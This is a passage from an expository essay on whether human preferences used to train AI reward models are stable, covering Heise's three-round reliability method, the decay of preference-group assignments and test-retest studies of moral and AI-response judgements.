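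In 1969, the sociologist David Heise proposed a solution that uses three rounds. Hout and Hastings (2012) set it out in full in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*. It works because noise weakens the correlation between two rounds by the same amount however far apart they are, whereas change builds up and so weakens the correlation between distant rounds more than between neighbouring ones.

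Suppose annotators rate how blunt they like their feedback, from 0 to 100, in three rounds a year apart. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. Stability is the correlation between people's true preferences in one round and in the next. Each observed correlation is then a product:

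r₁₂ = reliability × stability from round 1 to round 2

r₂₃ = reliability × stability from round 2 to round 3

r₁₃ = reliability × both stabilities

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

If the correlations are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.512, reliability is (0.64 × 0.64) / 0.512 = 0.8, and stability per interval is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. So these hypothetical annotators give answers with some noise and also have drifting preferences. The table compares them with two other hypothetical populations that would look identical after two rounds.

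| Population | r₁₂ | r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Stability per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Noise and change | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Change only | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.64 |

The method assumes that reliability is the same in every round and that errors are unrelated to people's true preferences and to their errors in other rounds. It also assumes that new influences on people's preferences are unrelated to the preferences they already had. Finally, it assumes that first-round preferences affect third-round preferences only through second-round preferences, so a person who has changed is no more likely to return to her old preference than others who share her new one are to adopt it.

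Context dependence violates the last assumption. If some teachers want much shorter replies during term than in the holidays, and they are asked in May, in August and again the following May, the two May rounds might correlate at 0.8 but each at only 0.5 with August. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.31 and a stability of 1.6, which is impossible for a correlation. Hout and Hastings suspect a similar problem in their own data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. Their rounds, in 2006, 2008 and 2010, spanned a recession. People who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 may have been more likely to be working in 2010 than people who had no job in either of the earlier years. Some of their estimates also exceeded 1. They attribute a handful near 1.1 to chance, but one question had an estimated reliability of 10.

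Smaller violations are more dangerous because the results still look sensible. Suppose annotators partly remember their previous answers, which raises the correlations between neighbouring rounds in the example from 0.64 to 0.70 and leaves r₁₃ at 0.512. Estimated reliability rises to 0.96 and estimated stability falls to 0.73, so noise looks like change. *Estimation of Reliability and Stability in Single-Indicator Multiple-Wave Models* finds that very short gaps between rounds often break the assumptions. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* adds that minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias the estimates badly, and that the estimates can vary widely between samples when stability is low. A developer using the method on annotators would need a large panel and preferably more than three rounds.

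Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. If every annotator moves ten points towards bluntness, the differences between them stay the same, so the correlations don't change and stability is 1. The average rating would reveal this shift, so the method's results should be read alongside it.

Three rounds can't settle the argument between Converse and his critics either. Take two hypothetical populations, each split evenly between A and B. In one, 64% of people have fixed opinions and the other 36% toss a fair coin every time. In the other, everybody has a fixed opinion but reports it correctly only 90% of the time. Both populations produce a correlation of 0.64 between any two rounds. In both, 82% of people give the same answer twice and 73% give it three times. The populations first differ in a fourth round, when 68.5% of the part-random population and 65.6% of the error-prone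 population have given the same answer every time. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take about 2,000 people. The difference between the populations matters a lot to a developer, because more questions would eventually identify everyone's preference in the error-prone population, but over a third of the part-random population has no fixed preference to identify.

### How a group assignment ages

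Once noise is accounted for, how quickly preferences change determines how long a group assignment stays useful. If two groups are the same size and people switch between them at equal rates, a stability of 0.8 means that 10% of people switch groups in each period.

The calculation extends to any number of groups. Suppose there are K groups, and in each period every person has a probability q of leaving her current group, with all the other groups equally likely as destinations. Let p(t) be the chance that she is in her original group after t periods. She can be there in the next period because she was there and stayed, or because she was elsewhere and came back:

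p(t + 1) = p(t) × (1 − q) + [1 − p(t)] × q / (K − 1)

If p(t) is exactly 1/K, it stays at 1/K, which is the chance of finding her in her original group by luck. Any excess over 1/K shrinks by the same factor each period, 1 − qK/(K − 1). The excess starts at 1 − 1/K, because the assignment is correct at the beginning. Therefore

p(t) = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × [1 − qK/(K − 1)]ᵗ

With three groups and a 10% chance of switching each period, the factor is 0.85. The chance that an assignment is still right falls to about 58% after six periods and 43% after twelve, and approaches 33% over time.

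An out-of-date group assignment can be worse for a user than no assignment. Suppose she gets a value of 0.8 from her own group's model, 0.4 from another group's and 0.6 from a single model pooled across all users. Her old assignment is worth 0.8 × p(t) + 0.4 × [1 − p(t)], which is less than 0.6 when p(t) is below one half. At a 10% switching rate, it is worth 0.606 in the eighth period and 0.595 in the ninth, so the pooled model is better for her from the ninth period on. The table gives the results for other switching rates.

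| Chance of switching per period | Assignment still right after 6 periods | After 12 periods | First period in which pooling does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 80% | 46th |
| 5% | 75% | 59% | 18th |
| 10% | 58% | 43% | 9th |
| 20% | 41% | 34% | 4th |

The break-even point is sensitive to the assumed values. At a 10% switching rate, a pooled model worth 0.7 would overtake the old assignment in the third period. A pooled model worth 0.5 would never overtake it, because even a completely scrambled assignment is right a third of the time and is worth 0.53. If the developers initially placed only 80% of people correctly and spread the errors evenly, the break-even point would come in the seventh period instead of the ninth.

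The formula's least realistic assumption is that everyone is equally likely to switch. Suppose half of the users never switch and the other half have a 20% chance of switching in each period. In the first period, 10% of all users switch, as before. But after six periods, 71% are in their original group rather than 58%, and the average never falls to the break-even point. A developer who looked only at the average would keep every assignment indefinitely, even though the half who can switch would be better off with the pooled model from the fourth period onward.

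Re-running the clustering and counting who has moved is also an unreliable way to measure q, because clustering errors can look like switches. Suppose nobody has changed, but each clustering independently puts 20% of people in a wrong group. With three groups, only 66% of people will get the same label twice (0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.02 for those who land in the same wrong group both times), and the other 34% will seem to have switched. A third clustering helps for the same reason as Heise's third round. If the apparent switches are all errors, the first and third clusterings will also agree on 66% of people. If the labels are accurate and 34% of people switch between one clustering and the next, the first and third will agree on only about 49%.

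### Steady group sizes and moving people

Tracking the size of each group is a poor substitute for this work, because sizes can stay the same while individuals move between groups. Imagine 900 users in three groups of 300, with a tenth of each group leaving every month and dividing evenly between the other two. Each group loses 30 people a month and gains 30, so its size stays the same. After six months, about 42% of users are in a different group from the one they started in. This can also happen when the groups are unequal. If a group of 600 loses 5% of its members to a group of 300 each month, and the smaller group loses 10% of its members to the larger one, 30 people move in each direction.

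The share of users who hold a preference can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users prefer blunt replies. Over a year, 200 users leave, including 120 who prefer blunt replies, and 200 others join, including 50 who do. The share who prefer blunt replies falls from 60% to 53%. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* describes a similar theory of public opinion, called cohort replacement, in which people keep their opinions and public opinion changes as one generation succeeds another.

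With the 900 users, the group assignments go out of date and need updating, while a pooled model remains just as accurate. With turnover, the old assignments are still right for everyone who stayed, but the pooled model needs refitting. Someone watching only the group sizes would miss the outdated assignments in the first case and might wrongly suspect the assignments in the second.

### Moving between groups, moving together and coming apart

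Individual users' preferences can change, and so can those of a whole group. The groups themselves can also stop describing users accurately, when preferences that used to go together no longer do.

Suppose two groups of 100 people differ on three questions of style. At first, everyone in Group 1 wants direct, short replies in plain paragraphs, and everyone in Group 2 wants hedged, long replies in bullet points. Each group's reward model predicts its members' choices perfectly. The table shows how each kind of change affects that accuracy and what the developers gain from two possible fixes.

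| Change | No repair | Move people to the model that now fits them best | Keep the groups and refit their models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people in each group adopt the other group's preferences | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Everyone in Group 1 comes to prefer long replies | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| The three preferences become unrelated to one another and to the old groups | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Once the three preferences no longer go together, about 25 people hold each of the eight possible combinations, and no division into two groups can predict more than 75% of choices. The developers would need more groups, or a method that treats the three preferences separately.

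A new survey of different people would detect only some of these changes. It would show that everyone now likes long replies. If each person answered all three questions, it would also show that the old groups had dissolved, because the answers would contain new combinations of preferences. But if 20 people had moved in each direction, the survey would still show two groups of 100 with the same preferences as before. The developers would have to ask the original users again to discover that a fifth of their assignments were wrong.

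The accuracies in the table hold only if people always choose what they prefer. If their choices matched their preferences nine times out of ten, even perfectly up-to-date groups could predict no more than 90% of those choices. Developers who see accuracy below 100% therefore need to know how often people choose against their preferences before they can attribute the shortfall to changing preferences.

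## How consistently people repeat the same judgement

The simplest way to find out how often people choose against their preferences is to ask them the same question twice. Researchers have done this on a fairly large scale with moral choices and on a much smaller scale with AI responses. People repeated most of their answers but changed a substantial minority within days. Much of this change looks like noise, although most of the studies can't show exactly how much.

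### How often answers change

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could attend up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. About 1,410 people took part, and the results come from the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

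Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, taking up 12 of its 60 places. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions each time to stop people from recognising the repeats. Two of the six were meant to be easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. Another two had two features favouring each patient and were otherwise equal, and the last two had four features favouring each patient.

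For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues calculated

response stability = times the person gave her more frequent answer / times she saw the comparison

Someone who chose the same patient in eight out of ten showings of a comparison has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and were most consistent on the two easy comparisons.

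These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Response stability also can't fall below 0.5. A person who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would score about 0.62 on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. She would depart from her usual answer 38% of the time, so a departure rate of 20% is more than halfway to guessing.

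An earlier, smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), gave similar results. Participants chose which patient should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered two groups, one of 19 people and a later one of 52. When nearly all participants favoured the same patient, individuals usually repeated their answers at least 99% of the time. On the four comparisons that divided participants most, they did so 86 to 90% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated comparisons.

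Careless clicking explains little of this. In the larger set, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer. On one comparison, one participant took 13.7 seconds on average when she departed from her usual answer and 9.1 seconds when she gave it, which suggests she was hesitating rather than rushing.

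Close calls better explain why people change their answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers to the other comparisons to estimate how that participant would score each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, by about four percentage points per unit of gap. Part of this link comes from the method, because someone who answers erratically gets small fitted gaps on everything. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall size, and still found a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability on the divisive comparisons.

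The Bradley-Terry formula predicts more reversals on close calls even for someone whose preferences never change. If she sees two patients as almost tied, she may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without wanting anything different. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't merely random, because it rises with difficulty, with the number of features a person weighs and with the time taken to decide. But noise alone would produce more reversals on difficult choices, so the link with difficulty doesn't show that the changes are something other than noise.

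This is still a problem for preference groups. Developers can't sort people using comparisons on which everyone agrees, so they have to rely on divisive ones, where individuals are least consistent.

### Whether the whole pattern of choices changes

Six repeated comparisons are a narrow test, so Keswani and colleagues also used the other answers. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, then another to her choices in the next session, and so on. They had each pair of models predict her choices on 10,000 random comparisons and measured how far the predictions agreed:

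model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. By the logic of Heise's three-round method, such a fall suggests lasting change rather than a constant amount of noise. But the correlation is weak, with time accounting for only about 1.4% of the variation in model stability ranks. Even people who attended all five sessions finished in eight or nine days, so we can't tell from this study how far their preferences would move in a year.

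A model fitted to only 60 choices also contains errors of its own. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a person who always follows one strict rule. In the second set, for example, the simulated person gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on down a list. The table shows how often the fitted models agreed with each other.

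| Models compared | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

More than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions would therefore appear even if she had followed a fixed rule perfectly. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of seven to nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But their simulated person applies her rule without error, even on close calls. A real person with a fixed rule and some noise in her answers would also fall short of 88%. A fairer baseline would make the simulated person answer repeated comparisons as inconsistently as real people do. Only a gap that remained after that would suggest that people change how they decide.

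The table also shows people agreeing with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but the difference would have been larger if every model had used a single session. The models for different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models for the same person used one session each. The extra data reduced fitting error, which raised the agreement between strangers.

### Four categories of participant

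Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability, which gave four categories.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on weighing many features, with little change |
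| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features, and their weights moved a lot |

Three-quarters of people were stable on both measures or unstable on both, and the two measures correlated at 0.65. Noise alone could produce this agreement, since erratic answers also lead to erratic models.

Surprisingly, the most orderly change occurred among people with stable answers. Keswani and colleagues measured how evenly each person spread their attention over the eight features, and in both categories with stable answers, attention became more concentrated from session to session. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a lasting change, or they may have got tired and started taking a short cut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the right explanation can't be determined from the choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

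The evidence of change is weaker for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. Keswani and colleagues report that these people's feature weights shifted further with each session, with a correlation of 0.74 between the shift and the session number. But they define the shift as a running total of squared changes since the first session, which can never fall and would rise steadily even for someone who answered at random. They acknowledge that this category may contain people whose answers are largely random. Its members also spent less time on each comparison than the 55 people who were unstable only in their repeated answers.

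### Prediction errors that grow with time

Keswani and colleagues then trained a reward model for each person on 80% of their choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

This gap could exist without any lasting change in preferences, because even a perfect model can't predict slips. If two people with fixed preferences chose against those preferences 5% and 20% of the time, the error rates of perfect models for them would differ by 15 points. In practice the difference would be larger, because the second person's slips also add errors to the data that her model learns from.

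Error that rises with the time since training is better evidence that preferences changed, because if people simply slipped at a constant rate, a model would be equally wrong about tomorrow's choices and next week's. Keswani and colleagues tested this by training each model on one session and applying it to all the later ones. For people unstable on both measures, error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. The rise narrowly missed significance for models trained on the second.

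To show the size of the rise, the table gives approximate error rates for models trained on the first session, calculated from the regression that Keswani and colleagues report. The 240th later comparison is the last one for someone who attended all five sessions.

| Category | Error at 10th later comparison | Error at 240th later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on both measures | 15% | 17% |
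| Unstable on both measures | 27% | 31% |

The unstable group starts 12 points behind, and the gap grows by only two more points over the next week or so. Some of the initial gap may reflect changes between the first and second sessions, but most of it is probably noise. The later growth is consistent with slow change on top of that noise.

Carelessness could also explain the growth. If participants became more careless as the sessions went on, their later answers would be harder to predict even if their preferences stayed the same. Researchers can check for this because participants saw each repeated comparison twice in every session. Growing carelessness would make the two answers within a session differ more often in later sessions, whereas changed preferences would make them differ from answers in earlier sessions but still agree with each other. Response stability combines repeats within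 and across sessions, so it can't distinguish the two explanations, but Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run the comparison.

### Whether changed answers last

Asking the same questions a third time shows whether people stick to a new answer. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), participants read six dilemmas and rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They did this three times, about a week apart. The analysis covers 288 people in the first two rounds and 241 in the third. On average, 14% of judgements switched sides of the scale between the first and second rounds, and 12% between the second and third.

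A third round of judgements can help distinguish random noise from a lasting change in preference. Suppose a person chooses between two answers with fixed probabilities, and each choice is independent of the others. If her first two answers differ, her third is equally likely to match either one, so half of all reversals should be undone in the next round. If the first reversal was a lasting change, her third answer should usually match her second.

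Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that the odds of a reversal in the third round were 4.9 times as high for judgements that had already reversed once as for those that had not. They conclude that changes did not generally persist. The odds ratio doesn't quite show this, because it doesn't measure what share of the reversed judgements reversed again. Combined with the overall rates, it suggests that this share was very roughly a third. Since that is less than half, some of the changes may have lasted. But some people with no settled view will have chosen the midpoint in the third round instead of crossing back, which also lowers the figure.

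Participants' own reports suggest that the reversals were mostly noise. About 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. The reversals were also spread across many participants. More than half reversed at least one judgement, and most of those reversed only one or two.

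### Repeated judgements of AI responses

People don't seem to choose between two replies from an assistant any more consistently than they choose who gets a kidney. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

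They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 cases, a test-retest agreement of 68.0%. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. Close calls were also the least stable in the kidney studies, but with a sample this small, the difference could easily have arisen by chance. If the 75 judgements were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%. The range is wider than that because only ten people supplied the judgements.

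Most of the disagreement is probably noise, since few people's preferences between answers will have changed permanently in three days. Some mismatches were also not reversals, because annotators could answer "about the same", and a move from a slight preference to indifference counted as a disagreement.

A reward model trained on the stronger preferences in this study predicted people's choices with 72.8% accuracy, which the researchers describe as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%. But a model's accuracy can exceed test-retest agreement, because two noisy answers disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with the preference behind them. If people choose against their preference 15.4% of the time, two of their answers will agree 73.9% of the time, while a perfect model would predict 84.6% of their choices. The reward model may therefore have room to improve by about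 12 percentage points. Developers who treat test-retest agreement as the limit on accuracy will blame noise for errors that a better model could avoid.

People are somewhat inconsistent even in judgements that depend little on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar pairs of AI responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a delay. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. They were evidently paying attention, since they gave identical responses the top score 46 times out of 48. So even attentive people can change a rating simply because they are unsure which point on the scale fits.

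### Contradictory scores and what lies behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for AI replies, for accidental repeats and found 683 cases in which the same annotator had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 19.9%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median annotator, however, contradicted herself on 56.4% of her pairs. Both figures can be right only if the annotators with the most pairs were unusually consistent, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often people in general contradict themselves.

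To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the contradictions in which the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were the same. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, whose scores were 15 to 90 points apart, into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Noise or fluidity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 | Noise |
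| Constructed preference: several fair ways to judge the reply | 14 (32%) | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a story scored 100 and 50 | Noise or context dependence |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Noise |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Unclear |

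Ghafouri and colleagues made these classifications by reading each case and considering the kind of exchange, the quality of the reply, how the scores differed, whether different standards could conflict and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They then made an overall judgement, and they acknowledge that other researchers might place borderline cases differently. They classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 exchanges involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they used the kind of exchange to help choose the category.

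The percentages are shares of the 44 contradictions, not of all annotations. The sample excludes identical exchanges that an annotator scored consistently, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how many scores in PRISM don't reflect a preference. Noise is still the most likely explanation for at least 29 of the 44 contradictions. The sample contains no clear case of lasting change, but it was unlikely to reveal one, because that would require further scores showing that the annotator kept her new view.

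Ghafouri and colleagues used a second dataset, PluriHarms, to test whether wording affects people's judgements. Annotators rated how harmful prompts were, and three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

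The averages suggest that ratings changed for different reasons in different pairs of prompts. For the reactor prompts, the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7 with the second wording, so the new wording lowered many people's ratings. For two prompts about security research, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because the individual shifts cancelled out, as noise would.

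Noise doesn't always cancel out, though. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the effect, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will show little inconsistency. Whatever the cause, a developer who filters out inconsistent annotators may also remove a more lenient point of view.

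Developers also cannot easily identify inconsistent annotators in advance. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' consistency, so grouping people by these traits would leave inconsistent annotators spread across every group.

### Sorting people by a few dozen choices

The effect of noise on group assignments depends on how many comparisons each person makes on which the groups disagree. Suppose two groups disagree on a quarter of all comparisons. If a new user makes 20 comparisons, five of them distinguish the groups, and the system puts her in the group that matches most of those five. If she makes 60, the system can use 15.

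The retest figures give a rough idea of how noisy her choices would be. If every mismatch is noise, a test-retest agreement of 68% means people choose against their preference 20% of the time. The rate is about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The table uses rounded rates and assumes that slips are independent. Its last column shows how many people would falsely appear to change groups if the system sorted them twice using fresh comparisons.

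| Choices against preference | Comparisons made | People in the wrong group | Apparent switches on re-sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 20 | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 20 | 16% | 27% |
| 20% | 60 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 60 | 5% | 10% |

Independent noise is thus a serious problem with 20 comparisons and a modest one with 60. This favours preference groups, since a person can be quite unreliable on single questions and still be easy to place in a group. However, the groups have to disagree often enough. If they disagreed on only one comparison in twelve, 60 comparisons would contain five useful ones, and the table's error rates for 20 comparisons would apply. Sorting people is also harder with more than two groups.

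Errors that occur together are more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose a user is in a hurry one day in ten, and on those days she consistently chooses like a member of the other group. If she makes all her comparisons in one sitting, the system has a 10% chance of putting her in the wrong group, whether she judges 20 pairs or 200. A wrong assignment will also have high confidence, because her answers will be consistent with each other. Spreading the comparisons over several days would reduce this risk, and repeating a few of them would show developers how far to trust the result.

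## How much preferences depend on the situation

If a user is in a hurry every weekday morning and wants shorter replies then, her choices follow a pattern, and a system that took account of the time could serve her well. This is different from picking the wrong reply by mistake because she is in a hurry. Psychologists have found that people's behaviour varies a great deal between situations, but researchers know much less about whether people's preferences between AI responses vary in the same way.

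### Preferences formed while choosing

Reward learning treats a choice as evidence of a preference that the person already had. But the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The same person's answers to two questions can then conflict when they should agree.

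Preference reversals are the best-known evidence that preferences depend on the situation. In a 1990 article, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler describe an experiment with two bets, one offering an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and the other a 1/9 chance of winning $40. When participants chose between the bets, 71% took the likely small win. When they put a price on each bet, 67% priced the long shot higher. So at least 38% chose the likely win but priced the long shot higher. Random errors can't easily explain this, because they should produce about as many reversals in the opposite direction, and at most 29% of participants can have reversed that way. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prizes, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

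Wording can have a similar effect. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the two figures are equivalent. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from such results that asking people about their preferences helps to shape those preferences.

Developers of AI systems also ask for preferences in different ways. Some datasets contain pairwise comparisons, while others, such as PRISM, contain scores. Seeing two replies side by side might make an annotator notice which is shorter, while scoring each reply might make her think harder about accuracy. Her comparisons could then place her in one preference group and her scores in another, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

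Constructed preferences needn't be random. The reversal with the bets is predictable, so it counts as context dependence, where the context includes the form of the question. Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layered. Hunger or a shortage of money can quickly change what people want, while their values last much longer. Someone might therefore build different preferences from the same values in different situations. These experiments show that the situation can affect preferences, but measuring how much requires observing the same people repeatedly.

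### Stable averages and varying behaviour

Personality psychologists divide each measurement of a person into three parts:

measurement = trait + state + error

The trait is the person's stable average. The state is how far she really is from that average on a particular occasion, and the error is whatever the measurement gets wrong. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all the variation that comes from differences in people's traits:

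ICC = trait variance / (trait variance + state variance + error variance)

An ICC of 1 would mean that each person always gets the same score, and an ICC of 0 would mean that people do not differ from one another in any stable way.

In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), William Fleeson reports three studies in which people rated their behaviour several times a day during two to three weeks of everyday life. They used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how well traits such as extraversion described what they were doing. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. In a later summary, *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Fleeson notes that one person's behaviour varied more between occasions than people's averages differed from one another. Yet those averages were stable, with a correlation of about 0.9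 between one period and another.

Both findings can be true because averaging removes most of the ups and downs. Suppose the ICC for single reports is 0.3 and each report's state and error are unrelated to the next report's. Two single reports from the same person will correlate at 0.3. For averages of n reports, the correlation is

n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

With three reports a day for a week, n is 21 and the correlation between two weekly averages is 6.3 / 7 = 0.9. Similarly, a system could estimate a user's average preferences very accurately and still predict poorly what she wants from the next reply.

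In Fleeson's studies, how extraverted a person acted depended partly on the time of day and how many others were present, so the variation wasn't all error. Some people also reacted to these cues more strongly than others.

The ICC depends heavily on what researchers measure. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) cite values of 0.18 to 0.33 for momentary personality in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. But *The link between the gender role self-concept and psychobiological stress*, which followed 82 people in daily life, found ICCs of 0.62 and 0.68 for two aspects of how people saw themselves. *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* draws on 222 studies with over a million observations and finds that the share of variation within people depends on the subject and method. An ICC for personality therefore can't be used to estimate the ICC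 for preferences between AI responses.

### A study of 1,667 Reddit users

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure traits and states from text. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from different subreddits (communities devoted to particular topics). They extracted psychological clues from each of the 5,001 posts in two ways, using a program that looks up words in specialised dictionaries and using the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o then used each set of clues to fill in questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 dimensions covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

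Harry and colleagues report an average ICC of about 0.27 and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do. This would be a serious problem for any system that relies on fixed profiles. If the ICC is 0.27, a user's scores in two contexts correlate at 0.27, so scores in one context can predict only about 7% of the variance in the other (0.27 squared). Even a perfect fixed profile, which would give the user's true average across contexts, could explain only 27% of the variance, because the rest consists of departures from that average.

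These figures include error in the share of variance attributed to state. If the scores had a reliability of 0.6, 40% of their variance would be error, and the stable share of the real variation would be 0.27 / 0.6 = 45%. Harry and colleagues couldn't separate state from error because each user had only one post per context. A second post by the same user in the same subreddit would help show whether her profile there was typical of her.

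The error is probably much larger than 40%. For the same post and the same dimension, scores from the two extraction methods correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues reply that the methods produce profiles of similar shape, since the 26 scores from one method correlated at 0.71 with the 26 from the other. But they calculated this from raw scores, and almost everyone scores higher on benevolence than on gambling, so even very different profiles can correlate strongly. Two of their example users, one supportive and conventional and the other distressed and vulnerable, correlate at about 0.9 on the 16 scores listed for both. The 0.71 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the methods detected the same thing in a particular post.

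### Why the reported stability is too high

The small number of posts per user causes a further problem. An average of three posts still contains a third of the variance in the noise, so users' averages will differ even if the users themselves don't. Suppose every score is pure noise with a variance of 1. Users' averages will have a variance of 1/3, and a formula that mistakes this for trait variance will give

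(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25

The reported 0.27 is barely higher. Harry and colleagues say in their limitations that having only three posts per user inflates their estimate, and call it a likely upper bound.

Two members of the team, Harry and Feng (2026), have since corrected this figure in *Personas Are Not People*. They used a formula that removes this bias and found an average ICC of only 0.013 for the five main personality traits in the same dataset. The earlier calculations of 7%, 27% and 45% therefore don't describe these Reddit users, but they do show what an ICC of 0.27 would mean. The studies of momentary personality that Bauditz and colleagues cite found values in that range.

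Harry and Feng take the corrected figure to mean that almost all of the variation is within people, across situations. That would mean users had almost no stable personality, which is hard to reconcile with Fleeson's averages. More likely, the scores miss most of what is stable about people. If only about 6% of the variation in a score reflects something both extraction methods can detect, then 1.3% is roughly a fifth of that, close to the usual ICC for momentary personality. However, both numbers are so small that the match may be a coincidence.

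In their original paper, Harry and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that the variation within people was not just noise. Two of these were that the ICCs were similar across all 26 dimensions and for both extraction methods. The correction undermines both, because pure noise would also have produced ICCs near 0.25 for every dimension and both methods, with a spread of only about 0.01 in a sample this large.

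The third reason is stronger. Harry and colleagues correctly predicted five differences between subreddits. For example, posts in a forum about suicide showed more neuroticism and a weaker sense of competence, while posts about personal finance showed more concern with security and achievement. Context clearly affects what people write. But almost anyone writing about suicide will use distressed language, so these differences don't show how much individuals change.

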